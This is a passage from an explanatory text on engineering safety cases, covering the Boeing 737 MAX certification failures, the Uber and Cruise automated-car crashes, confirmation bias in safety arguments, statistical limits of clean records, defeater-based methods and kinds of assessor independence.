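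Simulator training might not have prevented the crashes unless pilots had practised a false MCAS activation with all its alarms. The incentive to avoid such training may have done more harm by influencing the design and what Boeing disclosed. In 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system because presenting it as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". The same year, managers rejected an engineer's proposal for a computed airspeed reading to check against the sensors, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training.

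### Boeing employees working for the FAA

The FAA can authorise a company to run a unit of its own employees who examine designs and test results and can certify, on the FAA's behalf, that part of an aircraft complies with a rule. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers, and they had to cover five Boeing aircraft programmes while also checking whatever the FAA had not delegated. Some were new and had little experience of certification.

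At the start of the MAX project, the FAA let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the certification plans, and it delegated more as work went on. It first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own staff, but later delegated those too. JATR believed FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. Nobody can test this, but the FAA's engineers would at least have had a reason to ask how many sensors MCAS used.

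Members of Boeing's unit could not easily take a problem to the FAA. Under Boeing's procedures, they had to try to solve it within the unit first, and to submit a summary if they spoke to an FAA engineer. In a 2016 Boeing survey, which a whistleblower gave to the House committee, 39% of the members who responded said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey does not show that pressure changed any particular finding, and people who felt pressure may have been more likely to respond, or more afraid to. But Boeing ran the survey during the busiest period of MAX certification, so managers had evidence of the problem before the aircraft entered service.

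The committee documented four cases on the MAX in which members of the unit did not pass on important information, though not all of these cases broke FAA rules. In one, a cockpit alert meant to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft because of a software error. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, and a member of the unit agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. Boeing kept delivering aircraft and did not tell airlines or the FAA until after the Lion Air crash. The alert would not have stopped MCAS, but it could have directed a crew, or the mechanics between flights, to the faulty sensor.

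### Whether the FAA could do the work itself

Most aviation authorities delegate because manufacturers employ far more specialists than a regulator can. If the FAA did all the work of Boeing's 1,500 people, it would have to hire many of them, and would then struggle to keep their knowledge current once they no longer designed aircraft. JATR accepted this and concluded that delegation does not in itself make aircraft less safe if the regulator stays properly involved. Its chairman, Christopher Hart, pointed to a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights, and a single passenger death on US airlines in more than a decade.

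That record is good evidence that the system as a whole worked well, but it covers mostly older designs. It provides little evidence about software that connects previously separate parts of an aircraft, and Hart himself warned that complying with every rule no longer guarantees safety in such systems.

The House committee's Democratic staff, who wrote its report without the Republicans, were harsher. They called the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient" and blamed regulatory capture. They described FAA managers overruling their own experts in Boeing's favour, including over lightning protection on the 787. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much, and 49% thought safety concerns would not be addressed. If these criticisms are right, moving work back from Boeing to the FAA would help only if FAA managers listened to the engineers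 doing it.

A narrower approach is for the regulator to delegate routine findings but itself review the assumptions on which a design depends. The FAA needed only a few experienced people, not 1,500, to ask what would happen if one MCAS sensor failed and the pilot took ten seconds to react, but those people needed an accurate description of the system and the authority to reject it.

### What changed after the crashes

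The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and activates only once each time the angle becomes too high. Pilots also have to train for it in a simulator.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA cannot delegate findings on a critical new design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond. It also has to approve individual members of units like Boeing's, and the law penalises supervisors who interfere with their work. These provisions directly address the failures on MCAS, but the FAA still depends on manufacturers to recognise which features are critical and describe them honestly.

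The law also set up a panel of experts to examine how Boeing and other manufacturers used their delegated powers. In its February 2024 report, the panel found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of the company over safety culture. Boeing had reorganised the unit that used these powers so that managers had fewer chances to retaliate against its members, but the panel thought they still could. In January 2024, a fuselage panel had blown out of a MAX 9 in flight because Boeing's factory had not refitted its bolts.

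After the crashes, the FAA also stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, and it did the same for the 787 in 2022. It renewed Boeing's wider delegation for three years from June 2025, and that September it let Boeing resume issuing the certificates in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the others. An airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. This check could have caught the missing bolts but not the flaw in MCAS, because the reliance on one sensor was part of the design the FAA had approved.

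## Safety arguments for automated cars after Uber and Cruise

Uber relied on the people behind the wheel of its automated test cars to correct its software within seconds, as Boeing had relied on pilots. On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, one of those cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit a woman in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet.

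Uber had no safety case for its tests. Cruise had published safety reports and crash statistics, but not a full safety case.

### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted its own sensors and software to a Volvo SUV. The car was traveling at 44 mph when its radar first detected the woman. The table is based on the second-by-second record in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

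| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | Switched between the same two predictions |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then riding along the next lane |
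| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow gently |
| 0.02 | | The operator took the wheel, at 39 mph |

The software predicted where an object would go from its type and its earlier positions. Each time it reclassified the object, it discarded those positions and started again, usually predicting that the object would stay where it was. It could recognise pedestrians, but it did not account for them crossing outside a crosswalk. So although the woman walked steadily across the road, the software treated her as a series of new objects, and until the last 1.5 seconds it did not predict that any of them would be in the car's path.

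Uber's engineers had introduced the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. After that second, the car would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision, not if braking would only reduce the speed of impact.

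Removing the delay would not have prevented the collision. Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the hardest braking the software allowed, and it had only 1.2. By a rough calculation, if the car had started braking at once within those limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, it would have hit her at about 23 mph, a speed pedestrians are much more likely to survive.

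### The attentive operator

Uber's unwritten argument was that immature software was acceptable because an attentive person would catch its mistakes. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. But the operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked up about one second before the impact.

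The NTSB named the Uber safety driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber for failing to plan for "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that seldom fails. The driver had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving.

Uber had evidence that its operators did not always pay attention. In the eleven months to February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy, even though supervisors rarely looked at the footage from the cameras inside the cars. In autumn 2017 it had stopped putting a second operator in each car, which let it run more cars. Having a second person there would have made it much harder for the first to watch television, although the second person's job had been to make notes on a laptop.

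Different parts of Uber also made different assumptions about pedestrians. Its trainers used motorised dummies to teach operators to expect people crossing outside crosswalks, but its software made no allowance for people doing so. The fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians. A shared hazard log would probably have exposed the contradiction.

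Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that system working. The car missed the woman in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors. Uber had switched the system off because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Uber and Volvo solved both problems within nine months of the crash.

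Nobody at Uber had the job of putting these facts together. The test programme had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in the field. The NTSB attributed Uber's failings to an inadequate safety culture, and could point to specific checks that Uber had the equipment to make but seldom made. Investigators often use the phrase more loosely.

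No regulator had asked for a safety argument either. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing with a person on board. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not evaluate them. Only 16 developers had submitted one by late 2019, when 62 held permits to test in California. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the assessments compulsory and judge whether the safeguards in them were adequate.

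### Uber's framework and UL 4600

In July 2019 Uber published a "Safety Case Framework", a diagram of the claims it would have to support before it could call its cars acceptably safe. It grouped the claims under five headings: proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. "Proficient" covered driving when everything works, and "fail-safe" covered driving when something breaks.

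Safety engineers discussed Uber's safety case framework in a mailing-list thread called *Uber Advanced Technologies Group publishes its "Safety Case Framework"*. Hunter (2019) pointed out that the goals were only summaries, without the strategy or context that should connect them to evidence. He also noticed that Uber treated quick software updates as a protection against hackers, although an update can make a car unsafe. Martyn (2019) asked why Uber was reinventing methods that companies such as Airbus, Siemens and Boeing already used. Boeing was an awkward example, because the second 737 MAX had crashed four months earlier, but he was right that Uber risked repeating old mistakes. Martin (2019) was more generous. He thought Uber had set a standard of openness that no regulator had required, while its competitors had sent NHTSA little more than marketing.

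Aurora, another developer of automated vehicles, bought Uber's programme in 2021 and uses the same five headings in its own framework. Aurora says the framework sets out what the finished argument must achieve and leaves its engineers to decide how to achieve it. This flexibility is useful for new technology, but it means an outsider who reads the framework learns only what Aurora intends to prove, not whether it has proved it.

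UL 4600, an American standard first published in April 2020, deals with the risk that the author of a safety case will forget something. Its principal author was Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University. The standard contains long lists of topics, hazards and common mistakes that the safety case's author has to consider, but it does not set a maximum crash rate or a driving test. The author must always cover some items, may leave out others only with a reason, and can treat the rest as suggestions. The standard also calls for an independent assessor, and for measurements on the road that would show if a claim in the safety case had become false.

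The lists are a good defence against missed hazards. An author who had to explain how a car predicts the movements of people outside crosswalks would have found the gap in Uber's software. But the standard was written for cars that drive without human supervision, so it would not have covered Uber's tests with an operator.

Lists of questions can't show whether an answer is true, and an author can work through them as mechanically as the consultants whom Haddon-Cave criticised. Suppose a list includes the question of what the car does after it hits someone. The author could write that it pulls over to a safe place, and a reviewer might find nothing wrong with that. Lists also leave the hardest work to the author. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) says that safety cases have become best practice for automated vehicles since UL 4600 came out, but it also describes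 difficulties that the standard does not remove, including the complexity of the roads and the novelty of the technology.

### Why the Cruise car moved again

In the San Francisco crash, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing the road against the signal and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Cruise car started to brake a quarter of a second before hitting her at 18.6 mph. A front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped with her underneath. It set off again about a twentieth of a second later.

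Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, worked out why. Cruise filed Exponent's findings with a state regulator, together with a longer report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel (Cruise, 2024). After a collision, the car's software chose its response partly based on where the car had been hit. A frontal collision would have led to an emergency stop. After a side collision, which the software treated as less severe, the car was supposed to pull over to the outermost lane.

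The software located the point of impact by checking where its lidar, a laser scanner, had last tracked the object. The woman was so close to the front of the car that the lidar could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the software classified the collision as a side impact. Even with that classification, the car did not need to move, because it was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane.

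The car reached 7.7 mph. It stopped after 20 feet because the woman's body interfered with one of its wheels, which the software treated as a fault in the car. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. One of its cameras had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time.

Cruise's engineers had designed the pullover to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop away from traffic. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that the name overstates the maneuver's safety, because moving the car before anyone knows where the victim is may be riskier than keeping it still. He suspects that the designers were reacting to criticism of stranded robotaxis that had blocked streets. A brief wait would have done little harm, and Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over.

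People disagree more about the first impact. Exponent concluded that it "may not have been avoidable" and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. But it calculated that the car would have missed her if it had started braking when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. In its public summary, Cruise dropped the qualification and wrote that the car "unavoidably struck her".

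Koopman looks further back, to when the woman walked across the Cruise car's own lane. The car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was in the lane, because the software predicted that she would leave it in time. The software then predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with the two colliding, but it checked only whether either would get in the Cruise car's way. Koopman also objects that Exponent kept changing its standard. It accepted the car's confident acceleration towards a pedestrian as something a skilled robot can do, then excused the car's late braking because a human could not have reacted in time.

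None of this affects the judgement on the dragging. Exponent itself found that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

### The claim that crash rates could not support

In September 2023, days before the crash, Cruise published a comparison of its first million driverless miles with the record of human ride-hail drivers. It reported that its cars had 65% fewer collisions, and 74% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury. After the crash, Cruise said this was the first time in more than five million miles that one of its cars had been involved in injuring a pedestrian.

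All these figures could be right, and they are evidence that the car seldom hit anything, but the claim that failed was that the car would behave safely after it had hit someone.

A count of collisions leaves out the dragging, because the car had already hit the woman when it dragged her the next 20 feet. The five million miles also hadn't tested what the car would do with an injured pedestrian underneath it, since no earlier crash had injured one. A car that injures fewer pedestrians produces less evidence of how it behaves after injuring one. Cruise needed either other evidence, such as trials with dummies under the car, or a rule that the car stays where it is after any impact with a possible person until a human has looked.

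According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's engineering and safety staff asked the day after the crash whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the data did not justify it, given the same overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". He was probably right that a repeat within days was unlikely. But a record of rare collisions was poor evidence of how the cars would behave after one, and the software had just handled that situation badly. A month later, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software.

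### What Cruise told the regulators

By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. That day the company briefed NHTSA, California's Department of Motor Vehicles and the San Francisco mayor's office. Its staff planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself", but the internet connection kept failing, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. A Cruise lawyer considered the dragging the "biggest issue", according to notes from the preparation for the NHTSA meeting.

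Cruise then left the dragging out of two written reports to NHTSA. Its press staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately, even after they knew this was false. But Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day. It also showed the video without technical trouble to the city's police, fire and transport officials, and discussed the dragging with them.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, working for Cruise and GM, concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. The firm did not interview the regulators. In November 2024, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. That admission is hard to reconcile with the firm's conclusion about intent.

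The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Vogt resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise faced a possible fine of $1.5 million over the alleged cover-up and had offered $75,000. It eventually paid California's utilities regulator $112,500, as well as $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 under the agreement with prosecutors. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) cites a news report that Cruise settled with the injured woman for more than $8 million.

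In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. GM cited cost and competition, so the crash may not have been decisive, but the suspension had taken Cruise's driverless cars off the road while its competitors expanded. The three fines came to about $2.1 million, and losing the regulators' trust probably cost the company far more.

### Safety cases for automated cars in 2026

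Uber and Aurora adopted safety cases voluntarily. The SELF DRIVE Act, as introduced in the US House of Representatives in February 2026, would require manufacturers to have one for their automated driving systems. This arrangement would be closer to the US offshore rules than to a safety case regime unless a regulator also had to accept the case before the cars went into service.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up a system for the government to authorise self-driving vehicles, which must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Ministers plan to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. The government's code of practice for trials already asks organisations to write a safety case and publish a shortened version.

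Much will depend on how officials compare automated cars with human drivers. A car like Cruise's could pass if they compare average crash rates, but it would fail if they ask what a careful driver would do in each kind of situation, including the seconds after a collision, when such a driver would have got out to look.

Some operators now pay outside firms to audit their safety cases, which gives those firms a reason to be lenient. In November 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, announced that the German testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme. Like the Nimrod team's auditors, people who audit a programme can approve it without testing each claim about the cars.

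There was already evidence against one such claim. US drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, but that autumn Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped buses in Austin, Texas. Waymo changed its software, but the school district reported further violations. In December Waymo recalled the software on about 3,000 cars, and the NTSB opened an investigation the next month. Waymo had not reported any injuries from these incidents when it announced the recall. Passing a school bus without hitting anyone does not count as a crash, so Waymo's crash rate would not have revealed the problem. The school district found it using cameras on its buses.

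## Confirmation bias and claims inherited from older systems

Many of the people in these cases could have found their mistake by looking for it. Nimrod maintainers knew how often fuel couplings leaked, but they had little part in writing the safety case. One possible reason people don't look is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe. The psychologist Peter Wason produced the classic demonstration in 1960.

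### The 2-4-6 experiment

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. The students tried to discover the rule by writing down other sets of three numbers, with their reasons, and Wason told them after each set whether it fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident.

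Wason's rule was any three numbers in increasing order. A student who suspects "numbers going up in twos" might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Both sets fit Wason's rule as well as the student's, so the student becomes more confident in the wrong rule. Trying 1, 2, 3 would expose the mistake, because it fits Wason's rule but breaks the student's.

Only six students got the rule right first time, 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced any. Of the 22, 15 had not tried any set that conflicted with their own reasoning. The six had tested eight sets on average, while the 22 had tested fewer than four. After hearing that a rule was wrong, students more often than not tried another set that fitted it, and three announced the same rule again in different words.

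Wason designed the puzzle so that confirming tests alone would almost certainly mislead. He also asked students to use as few sets as possible, which discouraged checking. In ordinary life, testing what one expects to work is often sensible. But the students had nothing to gain from a particular answer, whereas someone writing a safety case may have a contract or a launch date that depends on reaching one.

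### Leveson's argument

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks that safety cases encourage this bias. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. A safety case asks its authors to show that a system is safe.
2. People who set out to show something look mainly for evidence that supports it.
3. The authors therefore miss hazards that they would have found if they had been looking for them.
4. Engineers should instead set out to show how the system could be unsafe.

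Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, limits the term "safety case" to an argument for why a system is safe. The Ministry of Defence defines it similarly but also tells people to try to refute the argument. *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020) reports that Leveson recommends trying to show when a system can become unsafe. An author who took the ministry's instruction seriously would already be doing much of this.

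Leveson's defenders can reply that authors seldom take it seriously. Haddon-Cave listed "self-fulfilling prophesies" among the shortcomings of military safety cases, because their authors argued that an aircraft was safe and did not examine how hazards might make it unsafe. In a 2014 mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Andrew Rae summarised another of Leveson's concerns, that regulators come to share the mindset of the people who present the evidence when they should act as opponents.

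Many safety engineers accept that safety cases risk confirmation bias, but they blame one-sided practice rather than the idea of a structured argument. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that Leveson's criticisms closely match Haddon-Cave's and proposes better practice as the remedy. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) reject some objections to safety cases because the objections rest on false premises, such as the idea that safety cases are only ever written at the end of development, but they call the risk of confirmation bias credible.

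Confirmation bias counts against safety cases in particular only if it is worse with them than without them. A contributor to another 2014 thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, summarised Leveson as claiming that people are more likely to wrongly judge a system safe under a safety case regime than under one in which they apply specific measures and tick them off. Peter Ladkin, a professor in Germany who studied system safety, was sceptical and asked why, if the bias was such a big problem, the engineers who make compliance findings in civil aviation did not suffer from it "in spades".

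Five years later, the 737 MAX crashes suggested that civil aviation did suffer from confirmation bias. Boeing recorded that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure, but kept assuming that pilots would respond within about four. This weakens Ladkin's defence of aviation, but it doesn't help Leveson's comparison, because Boeing was working under rules and compliance findings. It fits better with the argument, made in a reply to Ladkin's thread, that any regulatory regime is vulnerable to the bias.

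Leveson's alternative also still requires a safety argument. Suppose engineers spend a year trying to show that an aircraft is unsafe and fail. Someone still has to decide whether to fly it, and the reason for flying would be that competent people looked hard in the right places and found nothing. Somebody should check that claim and the evidence for it. Her advice is a good way to produce the evidence for a safety case, but it can't replace the decision that the safety case supports.

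### Fallacies in real safety cases

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), looked for faulty reasoning in three real safety cases. One was for reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe, another was for European air traffic control as a whole, and the third was for a radioactive waste store in Swiss clay. Two reviewers read each case separately, then agreed on which of their objections were valid.

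They found 29 fallacies in nine pages of diagrams about vertical distance, 14 in two pages about air traffic control, and only two in 22 pages about the clay. In one diagram, the authors claimed to have enough evidence that the training for flight crews was well designed, but three of their four supporting statements showed only that someone had specified parts of the training. In the air traffic control case, the authors argued that each region's airspace was safe but did not consider the handover of aircraft between regions.

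Only eight of the 45 fallacies were spotted by both reviewers. This was partly because one of them stopped marking a recurring mistake, but they also disagreed about which wording was ambiguous. When two careful readers overlap so little, there are probably more mistakes that neither noticed, so an organisation that relies on a single reviewer risks missing mistakes.

The study has limits. Greenwell and colleagues chose the three cases partly because non-specialists could follow them, and both air traffic cases were preliminary. They judged the reasoning, not whether the systems were safe. They expected to find fallacies, which exposed them to the same bias as the people they were studying. The tally doesn't show why the people who wrote the safety cases made their mistakes, since haste or lack of training could also have caused them. The case about the clay gives Leveson's critics some support,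 because it is a long safety argument with very few fallacies.

### Reviews that would pass anything

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for safety work that reassures people when they have no good reason to be reassured. They find it in past accidents and in everyday safety work. It occurs when an activity would have given much the same result for a dangerous system as for a safe one, so it could not have changed anyone's mind.

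As an invented example, suppose managers are 90% sure a system is safe and send it for review. The reviewers pass 99% of safe systems, but also 95% of dangerous ones. After a pass, the managers should be only 90.4% sure. If the reviewers passed only 20% of dangerous systems, a pass would justify about 98% confidence. The managers receive the same signed page in both cases, so they need to know how often the reviewers reject anything.

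Confirmation bias can make a review uninformative in this way, but so can neglect. QinetiQ's staff, for example, signed off BAE Systems' work on the Nimrod without having read the reports.

There is very little experimental evidence about people who write or review safety cases. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) tested whether the choice of notation influences the structure of an argument. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) cites that work as "some evidence" that Goal Structuring Notation leads to confirmation bias. Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials of whether their list of 33 fallacies helped reviewers spot bad arguments, but had not run them when they published the list. So it is reasonable to believe that safety engineers share a bias that psychologists have found in other people, but nobody has good figures for how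 much it harms safety cases.

### "It has flown safely for years"

People are especially likely to accept, without testing it, the claim that an old system is safe because it has never failed. Statisticians use a simple method called the rule of three to work out how strong a claim such a record can support.

Suppose a system has the same small chance *p* of failing in every hour, and each hour is independent of the others. The chance of getting through one hour without a failure is 1 − *p*, so the chance of getting through *n* hours is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

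*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

*n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3*

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p ≈ 3/n*

After 100,000 hours without a failure, *p* is 3 in 100,000, or one failure in about 33,000 hours. The record supports a rate lower than that "at 95% confidence", meaning that if the true rate were higher, there would be less than a 5% chance of such a good record. The true rate may be far lower, but claiming that requires other evidence.

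| Record without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible with it |
|---|---|
| 50 boat-years on the five sister patrol boats | One in 17 boat-years |
| The Shuttle's 24 flights before Challenger's last | About one in 8 flights |
| 100,000 hours | One in 33,000 hours |
| 3 million hours | One in a million hours |
| 3 billion hours | One in a billion hours |

Aviation's usual target for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion flight hours. Supporting that with a clean record alone would take 1,000 aircraft flying day and night for about 340 years. The short formula doesn't work for very small samples, but the full one still does. By the full formula, the three harmless losses of foam from the left bipod ramp that NASA's managers knew of are compatible with a 63% chance of disaster each time.

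Even these modest figures hold only if the future is like the past. If engineers changed the design after 88,000 of the 100,000 hours, only the last 12,000 are evidence about the new design, and the failure rate they support rises to one in 4,000 hours. The same problem weakens the Nimrod's thirty-year record, because the aircraft had carried its dangerous combination of equipment only since about 1989.

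A change of use has the same effect. If crews refuelled in the air on only a few of those flights, engineers can learn almost nothing about refuelling from the rest. Likewise, the angle-of-attack sensor had a long record on older 737s, but it had never controlled MCAS. Age is easier to overlook because nobody decides to introduce it. If a hundred new aircraft fly 1,000 hours each, they accumulate 100,000 hours, but none of those hours can show that a seal wears out after 2,000.

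The record also depends on what people count as a failure. All 24 Shuttle flights before Challenger's last landed safely, so Lawrence Mulloy could cite them as successes, although seven had damaged field joints. That damage was much better evidence about the joint than the 24 landings were.

Some official rules make it easy to use weak claims from experience. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, lets developers justify using old software for a new purpose by showing that it is "proven in use". One contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* otherwise saw no systematic bias among assessors, but did see one here, because the standard asks for little more than "adequate documentation" that failures are unlikely. To make the claim properly, a developer would have to show which hours of past use resembled the new use and count only those.

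### Arguing against the safety case

Several remedies use confirmation bias instead of trying to remove it. They ask engineers to look for reasons why the safety case is wrong, in the hope that the bias will then help them find faults.

The simplest remedy is to list defeaters, the doubts that could break a step in the argument. For example, the patrol boat's safety case might claim that the fuel hose will crack less than once in 30,000 running hours, because the five sister boats have run for a total of 100,000 hours without a reported crack. By the rule of three, that is just enough evidence to support the claim.

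| Doubt | What it attacks | How to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Hoses of this type have cracked on another navy's boats | The claim (a "rebutting" doubt) | Ask the manufacturer and other owners |
| Crews replaced cracked hoses without reporting them | The evidence (an "undermining" doubt) | Compare the number of spare hoses ordered with the number of cracks reported |
| The new boat's engine runs hotter than the old ones | The link between them (an "undercutting" doubt) | Test hoses at the higher temperature |

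Suppose the order book shows no unexplained spares, but shows that the navy switched to a cheaper hose after 85,000 hours. Only the last 15,000 hours now count, and they support a rate of one crack in 5,000 hours, so the author can no longer make the original claim. The navy could test the new hose, go back to the old one, or put a shield between the hose and the exhaust to make a crack less dangerous.

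*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that good engineers already ask themselves such questions. Writing them down lets others see which doubts the author considered and judge the answers. Bloomfield and Rushby, in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), want authors to record the search for defeaters as routinely as they keep a hazard log. They think outside reviewers are a good defence against bias but usually arrive when the design is already hard to change.

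Eliminative argumentation goes further and structures the whole case around doubts. The author lists every reason to think the system is unsafe, then tries to eliminate each one. Any doubt the author can't eliminate stays in the case as an open problem, where readers can see it.

Small doubts about each part of an argument add up. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied part of an argument that an AI model did not pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. It had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed to be about 99.3% confident in each component, assuming the components were independent. With 95% confidence in each component, they would have been only about 70% confident in the conclusion.

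Both methods start from the claims already in the safety case, so an author using either one can easily miss a hazard that none of the claims mentions, such as the lithium battery in the patrol boat's generator bay. A counter-case is better at finding such hazards because its author has to argue the opposite conclusion, "this bay will catch fire", and so must look for anything that could burn, anything that could ignite it and any reason the extinguisher might not work. Someone writing a counter-case for the Nimrod would have had to look for fuel and heat in the same place.

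A counter-case can be biased too, since an author who wants to show that a system is dangerous may exaggerate. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that excessive caution can lead people to collect unnecessary evidence or even reject good systems. A counter-case can also be too weak when the same team writes both cases, because the team can raise feeble objections and then answer them. Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in challengers from outside the company whose explicit goal is to find flaws.

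### What happened when BlackBerry QNX tried it

The most detailed evidence that these methods help comes from BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products such as cars. Between 2010 and 2016 the company prepared six safety cases for it, and all six satisfied the auditors. In 2018 it switched to eliminative argumentation for the same product and found more than twenty problems it had missed. Hobbs, who works there, says some were trivial to fix. Others took longer, and the company had to send its certifier 13 requests for permission to correct them over time.

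In earlier years, the engineers asked programmers whether they always published the results of an automatic check when they submitted new code. The programmers said yes, and a sample of the records supported this. In 2018 the engineers asked whether anyone could think of a time when this had not happened. Some programmers said that people did not always repeat the check after revising their code, which had worried them for some time but had never seemed serious enough to report.

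This is a company's account of its own work, and there was no control group. A seventh review might have found something new whatever method the engineers used, and Hobbs admits that ordinary audits could have caught the problems he describes. But six rounds of conventional safety cases and audits had not caught them, so luck is a less convincing explanation. He does not say whether any of the problems would have hurt anyone.

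It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the new question rather than the new form of argument. If most of it came from the question, other organisations could get much of the benefit with little extra work. For example, the Nimrod team could have asked maintainers at RAF Kinloss when they had last seen a fuel coupling leak, without drawing any diagrams.

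## Independent assessors and regulators in practice

Authors who find it hard to attack their own safety case can have someone else do it, usually an independent assessor or a regulator. But "independent" can describe several arrangements, some much weaker than others.

### Four kinds of independence

An assessor can be a different person from the safety case's author, work for a different organisation, be paid by someone else, or have the power to stop the work.

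| Kind of independence | What it helps with | Where it was not enough |
|---|---|---|
| A different person | Noticing mistakes the author no longer sees | Boeing's certification staff checked their colleagues' work but had the same employer |
| A different organisation | Resisting pressure from the author's managers | QinetiQ signed off BAE Systems' work on the Nimrod without reading the reports |
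| A different paymaster | Giving bad news without losing income | The Northern Territory's official did not work for PTTEP but barely checked its well plans |
| The power to stop the work | Making people act on an objection | Japan's nuclear regulator let TEPCO keep running Fukushima Daiichi without better flood protection |

Suppose the boatyard that builds the patrol boat writes the safety case and hires a consultant to check it. The consultant works for a different organisation, but the yard pays the fee and can choose someone more lenient next time. If the navy hires the consultant instead, the yard loses that influence, but the navy's project manager may still overrule the consultant to meet a delivery date.

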